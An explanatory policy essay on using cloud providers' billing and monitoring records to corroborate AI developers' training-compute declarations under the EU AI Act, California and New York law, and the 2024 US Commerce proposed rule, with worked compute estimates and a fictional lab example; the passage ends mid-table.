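# Cloud providers' customer reports as a check on AI developers' declarations

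## Why a developer's own declaration needs a second source

Under cloud reporting, a proposed way of overseeing AI development, companies that rent out computing power would tell a government which customers use very large amounts of it, and how much. Authorities in Europe and the United States have started to regulate AI models by the amount of computation used to produce them, but they mostly have to rely on the developer for that figure. Cloud companies have their own records of many of the same computations, which they keep mainly for billing.

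### Training runs and rented compute

An AI model such as the one behind ChatGPT consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. Training is the search for good parameter values. The developer starts with random values, runs a batch of text through the model, measures how badly the model predicted each next word, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The developer repeats this, batch by batch, through an enormous body of text. This long stage is called pre-training. The developer usually then adds shorter stages of fine-tuning on selected examples or reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. A training run is the whole computation, whether continuous or in stages.

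Compute is the computing power that goes into the work, usually measured in operations, or FLOP. An operation is one arithmetic step on a chip, such as multiplying two numbers. The largest training runs take more than 10^26 operations. A single chip that sustained 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years, while 20,000 such chips working as one machine would need about eight weeks. A large model does not fit into one chip's memory, and the chips normally have to exchange their results after every batch before starting the next, so developers want them close together and joined by very fast links. Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023) describes an early example, a system near Des Moines, Iowa, that the company built for OpenAI alone. It had more than 10,000 graphics processors and a connection of 400 gigabits per second for each server. It opened in 2020, and developers now train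 on far larger machines.

Most developers cannot build and run such a cluster themselves, so they rent. In infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the cloud provider operates the servers, storage and networks, and the customer runs its own software on them. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud are the largest providers. Oracle also rents out big AI clusters, as do companies such as CoreWeave that specialize in AI chips. A customer can also buy from a reseller, which buys compute from a provider and sells it on. The provider may then know the reseller but not the firm that trains the model.

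### What developers must declare today

The European Union goes furthest in requiring developers to report a compute figure. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries "systemic risk", which its developer must then assess and reduce. (The Act calls developers "providers", a term more often used for cloud companies.) Under the current wording on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a developer must notify the Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, and must include the information that demonstrates this.

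The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the Act let the developer estimate the figure by any method, whether from chip use or from the model's architecture, so long as the result is accurate to within 30% in the developer's own "best judgement". The developer must document its method and assumptions. It should count the operations that contributed to the model's abilities, including those used to generate private synthetic training data, even samples it discarded. It may leave out evaluations and failed experiments.

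The Commission's 30% margin of error can matter for runs near the threshold. A developer could in good faith estimate 0.95 × 10^25 operations for a run that took 1.2 × 10^25. That estimate would be within the margin but below the threshold.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also designate a model that nobody notified it about. But it first has to learn of the model, and the Act's channels for this are alerts from a scientific panel and complaints from companies that build on other firms' models. Neither group keeps records of how the developer trained the model.

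In the United States, the obligations come from the states, which use compute differently. California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation. The text in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. When it releases the model, such a developer must publish a transparency report giving the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions on those uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The required items don't include a compute figure, so developers don't have to disclose the number that determines whether the law applies to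 them, and a company that concludes it is below the threshold files nothing.

California's legislators seem to have recognized the difficulty. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions. It must consider, among other things, whether outsiders can determine who is covered. The statute's stated aim is for the definitions to be "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer".

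New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same threshold of 10^26, and the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, calls the two states' required transparency reports identical. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), large developers must also file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking regulator, and renew it at least every two years. The statement identifies the company, its offices, its principal owners and its contact persons, but again includes no figure for compute. A company can owe $1,000 for each day it leaves false information uncorrected. The office may add reporting requirements, so it could require a compute figure later.

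In all three places, then, the authority relies on the developer's own calculation. This is a weakness even if developers are honest. A company can miscount a run that it carried out in stages over several months, or choose a definition that suits it, and a threshold gives it a reason to prefer the lower count. Tests on the finished model would show some of its abilities but give only a rough idea of how much compute was used to train it. Tax offices deal with a similar problem by having employers report wages separately from the employee's own return. When a developer trains a model on rented chips, the cloud provider is in the employer's position.

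### From banks to cloud providers

The model for requiring cloud providers to report on their customers comes from banking. US banks must identify their customers, find out who ultimately owns the corporate ones, judge how risky each customer is, monitor what customers do, and report suspicious activity to the government. These know-your-customer (KYC) requirements exist to catch money laundering and terrorist financing.

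In May 2023, Microsoft proposed extending the "know your customer" principle from banking to AI. Under its version, KY3C, developers of powerful models would have to know the cloud they use, companies that deal directly with customers would have to know those customers, and labels would let the public recognise content made by AI. KY3C was part of a larger plan in which a new regulator would license the most capable models and the data centres that run them. Developers would give advance notice of large training runs, and data-centre operators might report "substantial uses of compute" that looked like such runs, so that the regulator could investigate.

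That plan already included both a notice from the developer and a report from the operator, though Microsoft did not present them as a check on each other. It wanted the operator's knowledge of its customers to reassure the regulator that developers had the right licences, and it offered the reporting duty only as one possible approach. Microsoft also had ties to both sides of the arrangement, as a cloud operator and as the company that had built OpenAI's supercomputer.

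In October 2023, Janet Egan of the Harvard Kennedy School and Lennart Heim of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, published a fuller design in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They urged the US government to introduce a scheme in four parts.

The scheme would set a compute threshold, measured in operations. Egan and Heim suggested the level of the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4, whose training had cost an estimated $50 million, so that the rules would cover only a handful of customers. Providers bill by the hour for each chip and can convert those hours into operations. A provider would track each customer's total, issue warnings at perhaps 50% and 80% of the threshold, and cut off any customer that reached it without completing the checks. Government and industry would have to revise the threshold regularly,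 because better algorithms let a developer reach the same result with less compute.

Providers would then have to verify the incorporation and directors of every customer above the threshold, and the people who control it or own at least a quarter of it. They would also have to ask in general terms what the compute was for, look into anyone the customer sublet it to, and keep records. They would report customers that matched a "high-risk" profile drawn up by the government.

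Egan and Heim also wanted a new unit in the Commerce Department with enough expertise to design and enforce the scheme, since providers would know far more about the technology than their regulator. They wanted the US to bring foreign partners into an aligned scheme, perhaps with a body like the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental organisation that sets standards against money laundering. They warned that otherwise customers who valued privacy might move to providers in countries with lighter rules.

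Much of the proposal addressed a gap in export controls. The US had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips. Egan and Heim argued that renting was easier to control than sales, because a provider can measure a renter's use and cut it off at any time, whereas a government cannot recall a chip that has left the country. They therefore opposed a blanket ban on Chinese access, which they expected to reduce US firms' market share and push China towards its own chips. They also wanted the scheme to improve oversight at home by showing officials which companies were at the leading edge of AI development and giving them early warning of large advances.

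Egan and Heim also mention, but only briefly, that customer reports could corroborate what developers declare. They write that oversight of compute would give the government a way to verify whether the leading AI companies were keeping their voluntary commitments on safety and security practices, which seven companies made to the White House in 2023. A provider's billing records contain little about such practices, and the check that Egan and Heim sketch would mostly consist of asking the customer to confirm that it followed them. Records of chips and hours are much more direct evidence of the size of a training run, which is what the European notification is about.

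Their design would serve that purpose only if providers also had to report large training runs by customers who aren't high-risk. Otherwise, providers would report only high-risk customers, and a well-known American developer training a model of typical size for its class would probably not count as one. The provider would have a record of the training run, but the government would have no report to compare with the developer's declaration. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring providers to report large training runs, but only those of foreign customers.

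### What a second record needs in order to count

A cloud report can confirm or contradict a declaration only if the provider can see the training run. Cloud providers have no record of runs on a developer's own cluster, and Egan and Heim left open whether a scheme should extend to compute that companies use in-house. When a developer rents chips, the provider knows their type and number, how they are connected and how long the customer used them, but its contracts generally bar it from looking at the customer's code or data. Some providers sell "confidential computing" services that make looking technically impossible.

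The provider's record also has to be comparable with the declaration. The bill covers everything the customer did with the chips, while the declaration covers only the operations that count towards one model. Egan and Heim estimate that developing a model could take two to four times as much compute as training it. If a developer splits its work between providers, each provider's record covers only part of the total.

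Finally, the provider needs a reason to report truthfully, because it earns money from the customers it reports on, and the largest AI developers are among the most valuable customers a cloud company can have. Banks' experience suggests that enforcement can overcome a reluctance to report. According to Egan and Heim, US regulators did not enforce the reporting rules of the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985, but customers also found more inventive ways to evade it.

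## What the 2024 US proposed rule asked of cloud providers

On 29 January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those that train large AI models. The proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), combined two requirements that had separate origins.

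The identity checks grew out of concerns about hacking. Foreign attackers rent American servers, use them to spy or steal data, and move to other rented servers before investigators can trace them. Some buy through foreign resellers that may not record who their customers are. Executive Order 13984, of 19 January 2021, directed the Commerce Department to propose rules on verifying foreign customers. The Department asked for public comment that September, but it had not proposed a rule when President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, on AI, in October 2023.

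Section 4.2(c) of the AI order called for providers to report whenever a foreign person used their services to train a large model "with potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity". Section 4.2(d) extended the identity checks to customers of foreign resellers. Both orders relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the president regulate economic transactions after declaring a national emergency.

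The Department wanted to catch foreign hackers and learn of foreign AI projects. It did not present the training report as a check on developers' declarations. But the report would have included an estimate of the operations in a training run, the most important figure in a developer's declaration to the European Commission.

### Providers and customers within the rule

The rule defined a provider as any "US person" offering IaaS, including American resellers. US persons were American citizens, permanent residents, companies organised under US law (with their foreign branches) and anyone located in the United States. The definition excluded foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies, after commenters argued in 2021 that including them would go beyond that year's order.

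The Department defined IaaS broadly enough to include free trial accounts, small virtual servers, whole physical machines dedicated to one customer, proxy services and content delivery networks. Most of the accounts within the rule would therefore have had nothing to do with AI training.

A foreign customer was one that was not a US person. Anyone located in the United States counted as a US person, including a French engineer living in San Francisco. For companies, the provider also had to look at the beneficial owners, the individuals who exercise "substantial control" over the company or own at least 25% of it. The rule would not apply to an account if the customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons, but a foreign founder with a quarter of the shares would make a Delaware company subject to the identity checks. An American subsidiary of a widely held foreign corporation was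 harder to classify because no individual might own 25% of it. The provider would then have to rely on "substantial control", and the Department was still asking commenters what that should mean.

### Identity checks and records

Each provider would have to write and follow a customer identification program (CIP), suited to its size and the risks of its products. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, it would collect:

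- the customer's name and address, and the places from which it would use the service;
- for a company, the country of incorporation and the beneficial owners;
- email and telephone details;
- the means and source of payment, down to the card number or cryptocurrency wallet.

The provider would also log the IP addresses from which the customer used or administered the account, with the date and time of each access. The Department left out national identity numbers because it considered them too burdensome to verify.

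The provider would then check these details against documents or by other means until it reasonably believed it knew who the customer was. Its program would have to specify when to refuse an account, when to let a customer start under restrictions or closer monitoring, and when to close an account after failed checks. The provider would keep the records for at least two years after the customer closed or last used the account, which the Department thought necessary so that law enforcement could consult them. Foreign resellers would have to run similar programs, and the American provider would have to drop a reseller that failed to correct its shortcomings. The Department expected to give providers a year to comply after publishing a final rule.

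### Certification, exemptions and special measures

Providers would certify their programs to the Department every year. The certification would give the number of IaaS customers, a list of foreign resellers and the number of foreign accounts whose holders the provider had not verified. It would also describe the provider's tools and procedures for detecting a foreign customer's training run. This description would have helped officials judge the absence of a report, which means little if the provider has no way of noticing a large run. The Department could also inspect a provider's program, on ten days' notice, and request an audit.

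The Secretary of Commerce could exempt a provider that ran an "Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program", under which it would look for signs of malicious activity, respond to them and keep its list of signs up to date. Cooperating with law enforcement and belonging to an industry consortium would count in the provider's favour. An exempt provider would not have to carry out the identity checks or file the annual certification. It would still have to report the training runs it found, but without certifying how it looked for them.

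The Secretary could also impose "special measures" ordering providers to refuse or restrict accounts. A measure could apply to customers in a country where significant numbers of people obtained American cloud services for cyberattacks or resold them for that use, or to a particular person with a pattern of such conduct. The Secretary would first consult other departments and consider the effect on American providers' competitiveness. A measure would lapse after 365 days unless the Secretary extended it. The proposal was inconsistent on timing. According to the preamble, a measure would take effect 30 days after publication, but the text of the rule gave providers at least 180 days to act. Both kinds of measure concerned hacking, so the Secretary could not use them merely because a foreign company was training a large model.

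### Penalties and estimated costs

A provider that failed to file a report or made a false statement could owe a civil penalty of $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction if that was greater. For wilful violations the maximum was a $1 million fine and, for individuals, 20 years in prison.

The Department estimated that the whole rule would cost companies between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. It assumed that the rule covered about 25 providers for the low figure, and added all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers for the high one, although it thought that most resellers did not sell cloud services. Even the high figure averages only about $93,000 a year per firm. Both estimates consist of staff time, such as 20 minutes to check each of 100 to 1,000 new accounts a year at each provider. Neither includes sales that providers might lose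 to foreign competitors.

### The training-run report

Under proposed section 7.308, a provider would have to report whenever it had "knowledge" of a covered transaction. The Department took this term's meaning from US export rules, under which a company also has knowledge if it is aware that something is highly probable. Officials can infer that awareness from a company's wilful avoidance of the facts, so a provider could not escape the duty by deliberately not asking what a customer wanted with 20,000 chips. But section 7.308 contained no express duty to monitor every customer. The Department asked commenters which warning signs should create a presumption that a customer was training a covered model, and proposed none of its own.

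The covered transactions were those "by, for, or on behalf of" a foreign person that resulted, or "could result", in the training of a covered model. Training meant any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, which would include fine-tuning. The Department gave four examples:

- A foreign company agrees to train a qualifying model on an American provider's machines.
- An American company invests in a foreign one and pays partly in cloud credits, with reason to believe that the foreign company will use them to train such a model.
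- An American company trains a model for a foreign client. The model doesn't qualify at the outset, but changes during training give the company reason to believe that it will.
- An American company trains a qualifying model for a foreign client on machines housed in a third company's building. The company doing the training has to report.

Read literally, the words "could result" would also cover a foreign company that rents a large cluster only to run a finished model for its users, because it could train a model on the same chips.

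The Department left open which models would count. Its definition covered any "dual-use foundation model" (a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that could pose a serious risk to security), or any other model with "technical parameters of concern", if the model also had capabilities that could help with cyberattacks. The Department's examples of these capabilities included disinformation and social engineering (tricking people into giving up access). A provider can hardly test for them before the customer has trained the model. In practice, coverage would have depended on technical conditions that the Secretary was to publish later and update as the technology changed. The AI order had set a provisional test of more than 10^26 operations on a cluster of a specified size and speed. The proposed text did not include that figure, and the Department said only that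 its conditions might include an amount of compute used in pre-training.

The report itself would identify the customer in much the same detail as the identity check, including its ultimate owner. It would then describe the training run:

- the estimated number of operations;
- the expected start and completion dates;
- training practices, including the main type of AI chip;
- the policies for protecting the trained parameters from theft;
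- any security incident in the past four years that had given someone unauthorised access to a model's parameters or source code.

The provider would have to certify that all this information was true, correct and complete. The Department estimated that a report would take 20 minutes on average, which seems low for a form that includes the customer's security history.

The list did not include the number of chips, so an official would have to ask for it. The official could then use it with the chip type and the dates to work out roughly how many operations the cluster was capable of, and compare this with the provider's estimate.

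### One foreign laboratory, step by step

Suppose the rule had taken effect as drafted, and a fictional French laboratory, Aubrac AI, wanted to rent 20,000 chips from an American provider for ten weeks. If each chip sustained 10^15 operations a second, the run would take about 1.2 × 10^26 operations. At an assumed $2 an hour per chip, it would cost about $67 million.

Aubrac is incorporated in France, so the provider has to treat it as a foreign customer. The provider records the company's address in Lyon, its bank account and its contacts, and learns that the founder owns 40% of the shares. It checks the founder's passport and the company's entry in the French business register before it opens the cloud account, and from then on it logs each administrator's IP address.

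Aubrac tells the provider's engineers that it needs the cluster to train a new model, so the provider has knowledge of the run. Suppose the Secretary has set the threshold at 10^26 operations. The two companies sign the contract on 1 March, for training from 1 April to 10 June.

| Event | Calendar days allowed | Date for Aubrac's run |
|---|---|---|
| Aubrac signs with the provider on 1 March | 15 for the provider's report to the Department | 16 March |
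| The Department sends follow-up questions on 2 April | 15 for the provider's answers | 17 April |
| The provider learns on 5 May that its report was wrong when filed | 15 for a corrected report | 20 May |
| Aubrac instead signs with a foreign reseller on 1 March | 15 for the reseller's report to the provider, and 30 from the signing for the provider to pass it on | 16 March and 31 March |

Officials could ask follow-up questions about any activities or risks that raised national security concerns. For Aubrac, they might ask how many chips it was renting or who was funding the run.

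By June the provider's estimate might be out of date. If the chips performed better than expected, the run could reach 1.5 × 10^26 operations within the same contract. The provider would have to correct its report only if it had been inaccurate when filed, and a reasonable forecast that later turns out wrong arguably does not meet that test. The proposal did not call for a final report at the end of the run. Unless officials asked again, their file would still show 1.2 × 10^26, while the developer's own declaration could give the higher figure. An official comparing the two might wrongly suspect misreporting.

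If the provider failed to report the run, the civil penalty could reach about $134 million, twice the value of the contract. Aubrac would not have to file anything itself, but the proposal also prohibited false statements made to the Department "indirectly through any other person". A laboratory that gave its provider false figures for the report might therefore be liable, although collecting a penalty from a company in France could be difficult.

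### American developers on American clouds

The proposed reporting duty covered only foreign persons, so it would have produced no report about an American developer training on an American cloud. If Aubrac were a Texas company with American owners, training for itself, the provider would have the same commercial records of the run but would report nothing. Microsoft's Iowa cluster for OpenAI would have been outside the rule.

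A separate 2024 Commerce Department proposal would have had developers and owners of computing clusters report directly to the government. This would have given the government American developers' own figures, but no cloud providers' reports to compare them with.

If Aubrac, the French developer, wanted to sell its model in the European Union, it would have to notify the European Commission, because its training run was far above the AI Act's threshold. The Commission would have Aubrac's declaration and the US government would have the cloud provider's report, so neither could compare the two without the other's help.

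The rule was limited to foreign customers because both orders behind it addressed threats from abroad. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) argued that the Department would exceed its authority even by requiring providers to collect and keep information on transactions involving only US persons. A reporting duty for American developers would face that objection more directly and would probably need a new statute.

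### The Stored Communications Act

The most serious legal objection to the training-run report was based on the Stored Communications Act of 1986. The Act bars companies that offer computer storage or processing to the public, which it calls remote computing services, from giving customer records to the government without a subpoena, court order or warrant. Exceptions include the customer's consent and emergencies that threaten death or serious injury.

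The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024), a non-profit that works on privacy and technology, pointed out that the Act's definition of a remote computing service is very similar to the proposal's definition of IaaS. The Act also protects the names, addresses and payment details in the training report. CDT thought that even a subpoena might not be enough to obtain the log of IP addresses, and that the government might need a court order. It asked the Department to drop the training report or limit it to companies outside the Act, or failing that, to explain in detail how the report could be reconciled with the Act.

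Salgado and Litt (2024) had made the same argument a few days earlier in *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem*. Richard Salgado was formerly Google's director of law enforcement and information security, and Robert Litt was formerly general counsel to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. They argued that a regulation or executive order cannot override a statute. They also argued that the Department could not rely on IEEPA, because courts normally give a specific later law priority over a general earlier one, and Congress had not put an exception for presidential emergencies into the Stored Communications Act. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* described a direct conflict, and the software industry associations SIIA (2024) and BSA also raised the problem.

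The Department stated in its regulatory analysis that the rulemaking did not conflict with any federal rules, but the proposal did not discuss the Act.

One possible reply is that customers could consent, although CDT considered the consent exception inapplicable and the proposal did not make reporting depend on consent. The Department could instead have let providers rent a very large cluster to a foreign customer only if the customer agreed to the report in the contract. It is uncertain whether customers would agree. The US-China Business Council, which represents American companies that trade with China, thought it "extremely unlikely" that customers would hand over confidential information for a provider to report to the US government.

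CDT noted that the government could already obtain customer records with a subpoena in a criminal investigation, or with a national security letter in a terrorism or espionage case. These tools are useful once officials have opened an investigation, but they are a poor substitute for the training report, which was meant to tell officials about runs they did not know of. Congress could resolve the conflict by adding an exception to the Act for very large training runs, so the objection is strong against a rule that the Department makes on its own authority but much weaker against cloud reporting in general. The same objection would apply equally to reports about American developers.

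### Privacy, vague definitions and evasion

CDT also objected to how much data providers would collect. Providers would have to keep names, payment details and access logs for every foreign customer, however small the risk, for two years after the account closed. CDT argued that this would attract the same kinds of attackers the rule was meant to deter, and would conflict with the data-minimisation requirements of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. It asked for a smaller set of data and a shorter retention period. The Department said investigators need the records when someone uses an account for an attack. That reason applies to hacking, which can be done from a cheap server. To check training runs, providers would need to identify only customers that rent very large amounts of compute, as Egan and Heim had proposed in 2023.

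Critics also complained that providers would have to sort all their users by nationality. The Department did not require them to verify Americans' identities, but they would have to exercise "reasonable due diligence" over anyone who claimed to be a US person. CCIA concluded that providers would have to check every customer. CDT expected them to ask for passports or green cards, because foreign visitors can also get American driver's licences, and to keep copies in case of an audit. It wanted the Department to specify acceptable evidence and require providers to destroy it promptly after the check. CDT's account does not mention that the proposed definition also counted anyone located in the United States as a US person, so proof of presence might have been enough in some cases. Nationality is hard to check for individuals with small accounts, but easier for companies that rent thousands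 of chips, because their incorporation papers usually show it.

Commenters also found the definition of a covered model too vague. CDT argued that almost any large model has "potential capabilities" that "could be used" for cyberattacks, especially as the Department's list of such uses included disinformation. Providers could then have to report to the government any foreign customer that rented enough compute to train a large model. BSA asked for clear definitions and thresholds. The Department planned to set binding technical conditions, which could have narrowed the reporting duty to a few training runs, but commenters had to judge the duty without seeing them.

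CCIA's *IaaS Multi Association Letter* (2024), a joint letter from industry associations, argued that the reporting requirement was impractical because providers do not readily have access to the information. Like BSA, it asked the Department to put the AI report into a separate rule. The objection about access is convincing for the customer's past security incidents and its protection of trained parameters, which a provider would have to ask the customer about, but much less so for the type of chip and the dates of the rental, which the provider knows from its own business.

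Some commenters on the Department's 2021 notice predicted that foreign customers would move to providers based abroad, mainly because of the special measures. In 2024, CDT made a similar prediction about the record-keeping. *Comments to the U.S. Commerce Department on Deterring Malicious Cyber-Enabled Threats* (2021), from the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), warned that the US government could appear to be interfering inappropriately with foreign users of American clouds. The Department would have to consider competitive harm before imposing a special measure, but its estimates for the identity checks and the training report left out lost business.

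Other commenters in 2021 thought that identity checks would fail because skilled attackers can avoid them. In *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* (2024), the Institute for Security and Technology described the drawbacks of identity checks as a deterrent and found the exemption for providers with their own abuse-prevention programs more promising. To make the exemption workable, it wanted the Department to specify the minimum contents of a program, allow time to set one up and give providers due process before revoking an exemption. Evasion is a stronger argument against the hacking provisions than against the training report. A hacker can do damage with a few servers rented under a false name for an afternoon, but a customer that needs thousands of linked chips for weeks has to pay millions of dollars and usually negotiate with the provider's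 staff.

### Revocation of the AI order and the status of the proposal

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, which removed the instruction to require training-run reports. He did not revoke Executive Order 13984, the basis of the identity checks. *Taking Additional Steps with Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, a White House message to Congress printed in 2025, lists that order among those that amended the national emergency over cyberattacks declared in 2015.

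The Department could therefore still adopt the identity checks under the 2021 order. That order covers verification, record-keeping and restrictions on malicious customers, but not reports on AI training, so section 7.308 would need another legal basis. The proposed rule's formal list of legal authorities included the 2021 order but not the AI order, even though the preamble cited the AI order as the source of the training report requirement.

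As of October 2026, searches under the rulemaking's number, RIN 0694-AJ35, return neither a final rule nor a notice of withdrawal. An agency can leave a proposal pending for years, so this one may still be formally open. Without a final rule, American cloud providers have no duty to file the training-run report the Department proposed.

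## What a cloud provider can see of a training run

The 2024 proposed rule would have required cloud providers to estimate the number of operations in a foreign customer's training run. A provider can make a rough estimate from its billing records, without looking at what the customer runs on the chips. To learn what the customer used the chips for, the provider needs closer measurements or the customer's own description.

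*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) is the first full account of what providers know. It draws on the privacy policies of large and small providers and on interviews with six companies between October 2023 and February 2024. It concludes that providers already hold most of the information needed to estimate how much compute a customer has used, and probably enough to tell large-scale training from other work.

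### What the provider knows from its own business

A provider knows who signed the contract and who pays. It knows the type and number of chips the customer rented, and for how long, because it bills on-demand servers by the second or hour and reserved ones by the day or month. It knows which data centre the chips are in and, because it laid out the network, which servers have the fast links that a large run needs. The largest linked group limits the size of a single run. Providers also meter data entering and leaving the data centre, and they track power use because they have to supply and cool the machines.

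Customers can falsify part of this record, such as a name, a billing address or a user's apparent location. But Heim and colleagues considered it "highly difficult or impossible" for customers to alter the record of which machines they rented and for how many hours. If a customer signed up under a false name, the provider would still have an accurate count of the chips it rented.

A cloud provider's bill does not show what the customer uses the chips for. A company that wants 100,000 linked chips will usually have spent months discussing power, storage and networking with the provider's engineers, who will probably know that it plans to train a model, but only because the company told them.

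### What monitoring adds

A provider can get more detailed evidence by monitoring the machines while they work. It can record how much data passes between servers and when, how busy each chip is, how fast it reads from memory and how much power it draws. According to Heim and colleagues, providers already commonly collect the network and power data to find faults and tune their services. Some also collect figures for individual chips.

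Pre-training should be fairly easy to recognise in such data. Tens of thousands of chips stay busy at a nearly constant level for weeks. They exchange results in a regular pattern after every batch, and little data goes to or from the internet. In inference, where a finished model answers users, requests arrive from outside, demand rises and falls over the day, and the servers work in much smaller groups.

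How much the provider can measure depends on what it rents out. If it rents out virtual machines, its own software runs underneath them and can read the chips' counters. If it rents out whole physical servers, the customer may control the operating system, and the provider can then only measure from outside, mainly at the network switches and the power supply.

### Code, data and confidential computing

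Contracts that bar a cloud provider from looking at a customer's code, training data or model parameters generally allow it with permission, for maintenance or when the law requires it. Providers also use encryption to protect this information, but according to *Compute Monitoring*, an article in a Harvard law journal, governments could still require them to obtain and disclose more than usage and payment records.

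Confidential computing would make such an order much harder to carry out. Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and in transit, but the processor has to decrypt the data to compute with it, and whoever controls the machine could in principle read it then. Newer processors and AI chips, including Nvidia's H100, have a "trusted execution environment", a protected area that hides code and data from the machine's owner even while the chip is working on them.

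This removes the provider's technical ability to inspect the work, which its contracts mostly barred it from doing anyway. It may also remove some detailed chip measurements, if the service switches them off to prevent information leaks. The provider can still see the contract, the number and type of chips, the hours, the power draw and the volume of network traffic, so it can estimate compute almost as well as before.

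The same technology could give regulators new evidence. The chip can produce a signed statement about the software it is running, which a customer could use to prove, for example, that it ran a particular safety test, without revealing its model. Heim and colleagues noted that researchers had begun to study ways to prove how much compute a training run used, but that nobody had fully validated such methods in commercial operation.

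### When the customer leases the building

Some developers rent a whole data centre and run the machines themselves. A provider that bought and installed the chips still knows their type and number, but it can no longer measure from inside the machines what the chips are doing. If the customer brought its own chips, the provider may know little more than the length of the lease and how much electricity the building uses.

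| Information | Rented servers | Rented servers with confidential computing | Leased building run by the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract and payer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chip type and number | Yes | Yes | Only if the landlord supplied the chips or the lease specifies them |
| Period of use | Yes | Yes | Dates of the lease |
| Power draw | Per server or rack | Per server or rack | For the building or its main circuits |
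| Traffic between servers | Volume and timing | Volume and timing | No |
| How busy the chips are | Often | Perhaps partly | No, except indirectly from power |
| Code, data, parameters | Not without permission or legal compulsion | No | No |

Electricity use still gives a rough idea of the size of the cluster. *Estimation*, the research institute Epoch AI's description of how it fills gaps in its data, calculates a cluster's peak power by multiplying the rated power of a chip by the number of chips, then by 1.82 for the other hardware in the servers and by another factor for cooling and other building loads. If each chip is rated at 700 watts and the building adds 20%, then 100,000 chips need about 150 megawatts. A landlord that saw a peak of 150 megawatts could work backwards to about 100,000 chips, but only if it knew the chip model. Newer chips do far more operations per watt, so guessing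 the wrong model could throw off the estimate of compute by a factor of two or more.

The landlord also loses some of the control that Egan and Heim saw as the advantage of renting out chips over selling them. It can end a lease or cut off the electricity, but it doesn't manage users' accounts on the machines.

### From chip-hours to operations

The basic estimate multiplies four numbers:

operations = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed of each chip × utilisation

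Peak speed is the largest number of operations per second that a chip can perform, according to its manufacturer. Utilisation is the average share of that peak that the chips reach. The European Commission's guidelines describe two methods, and a provider can use only the one based on these figures, because the other requires the size of the model and the amount of training data.

Suppose a customer rents 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, for 90 days. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the cluster could perform at most 7.8 × 10^26 operations. At 30% utilisation it would perform 2.3 × 10^26, and at 45% it would perform 3.5 × 10^26.

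Those last two figures are both above 10^26 operations, the threshold in California and New York. This cluster would pass it at a utilisation of only 13%. With 30,000 chips, the same calculation gives between 0.7 and 1.05 × 10^26 operations, and the provider would need a much better measurement to tell whether the run had passed the threshold.

**Utilisation.** Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or for results from other chips. According to Epoch AI, large training runs spread over many chips typically reach 30–50% of peak speed. A provider without measurements would have to assume a figure in this range. A provider that reads the chips' counters can estimate more accurately if it uses the right counter. The "GPU utilisation" shown by Nvidia's standard monitoring tool is the share of time in which the chip was running anything, so a chip can show 100% while performing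 a third of the operations it is capable of. A provider can fall back on power draw, but Heim and colleagues warn that power does not rise in proportion to performance and needs calibrating for each type of chip.

Chips calculate faster with shorter, less precise numbers. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and roughly twice as many on 8-bit ones. The Commission tells developers to count every operation equally, whatever the format. Developers have used 8-bit numbers to train large models, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), and a bill does not show which format a customer chose. A provider that assumed 16 bits could therefore report as little as half the true number of operations.

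The estimated number of chips needed for a training run depends on the peak speed assumed for each chip. Heim and colleagues calculated that a customer would need about 60,000 H100s for 90 days, at 34% utilisation, to reach 10^26 operations. Their result implies a peak speed of roughly 630 trillion operations a second per chip. With the 989 trillion that the Commission uses in its H100 example, about 38,000 chips would be enough.

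**Idle and failed time.** Customers pay for reserved chips even while they test the system, fix software or wait for data, so the chips perform fewer operations than the rental period suggests. In a cluster of this size, some chips will also fail during the run, and the developer then has to go back to the last saved copy of the model and repeat the work done since. Repeated work is harder to account for, because the chips performed operations that added nothing to the finished model.

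**Other work on the same chips.** Like the bill, the formula covers everything the customer did with the chips. This total, which Heim and colleagues call a "compute budget", is an upper limit on the compute used by any single run at that provider.

The table shows how far each of these uncertainties moves the estimate for the 100,000 chips.

| Assumption | Estimated operations |
|---|---|
| Peak speed throughout | 7.8 × 10^26 |
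| 30–45% utilisation | 2.3–3.5 × 10^26 |
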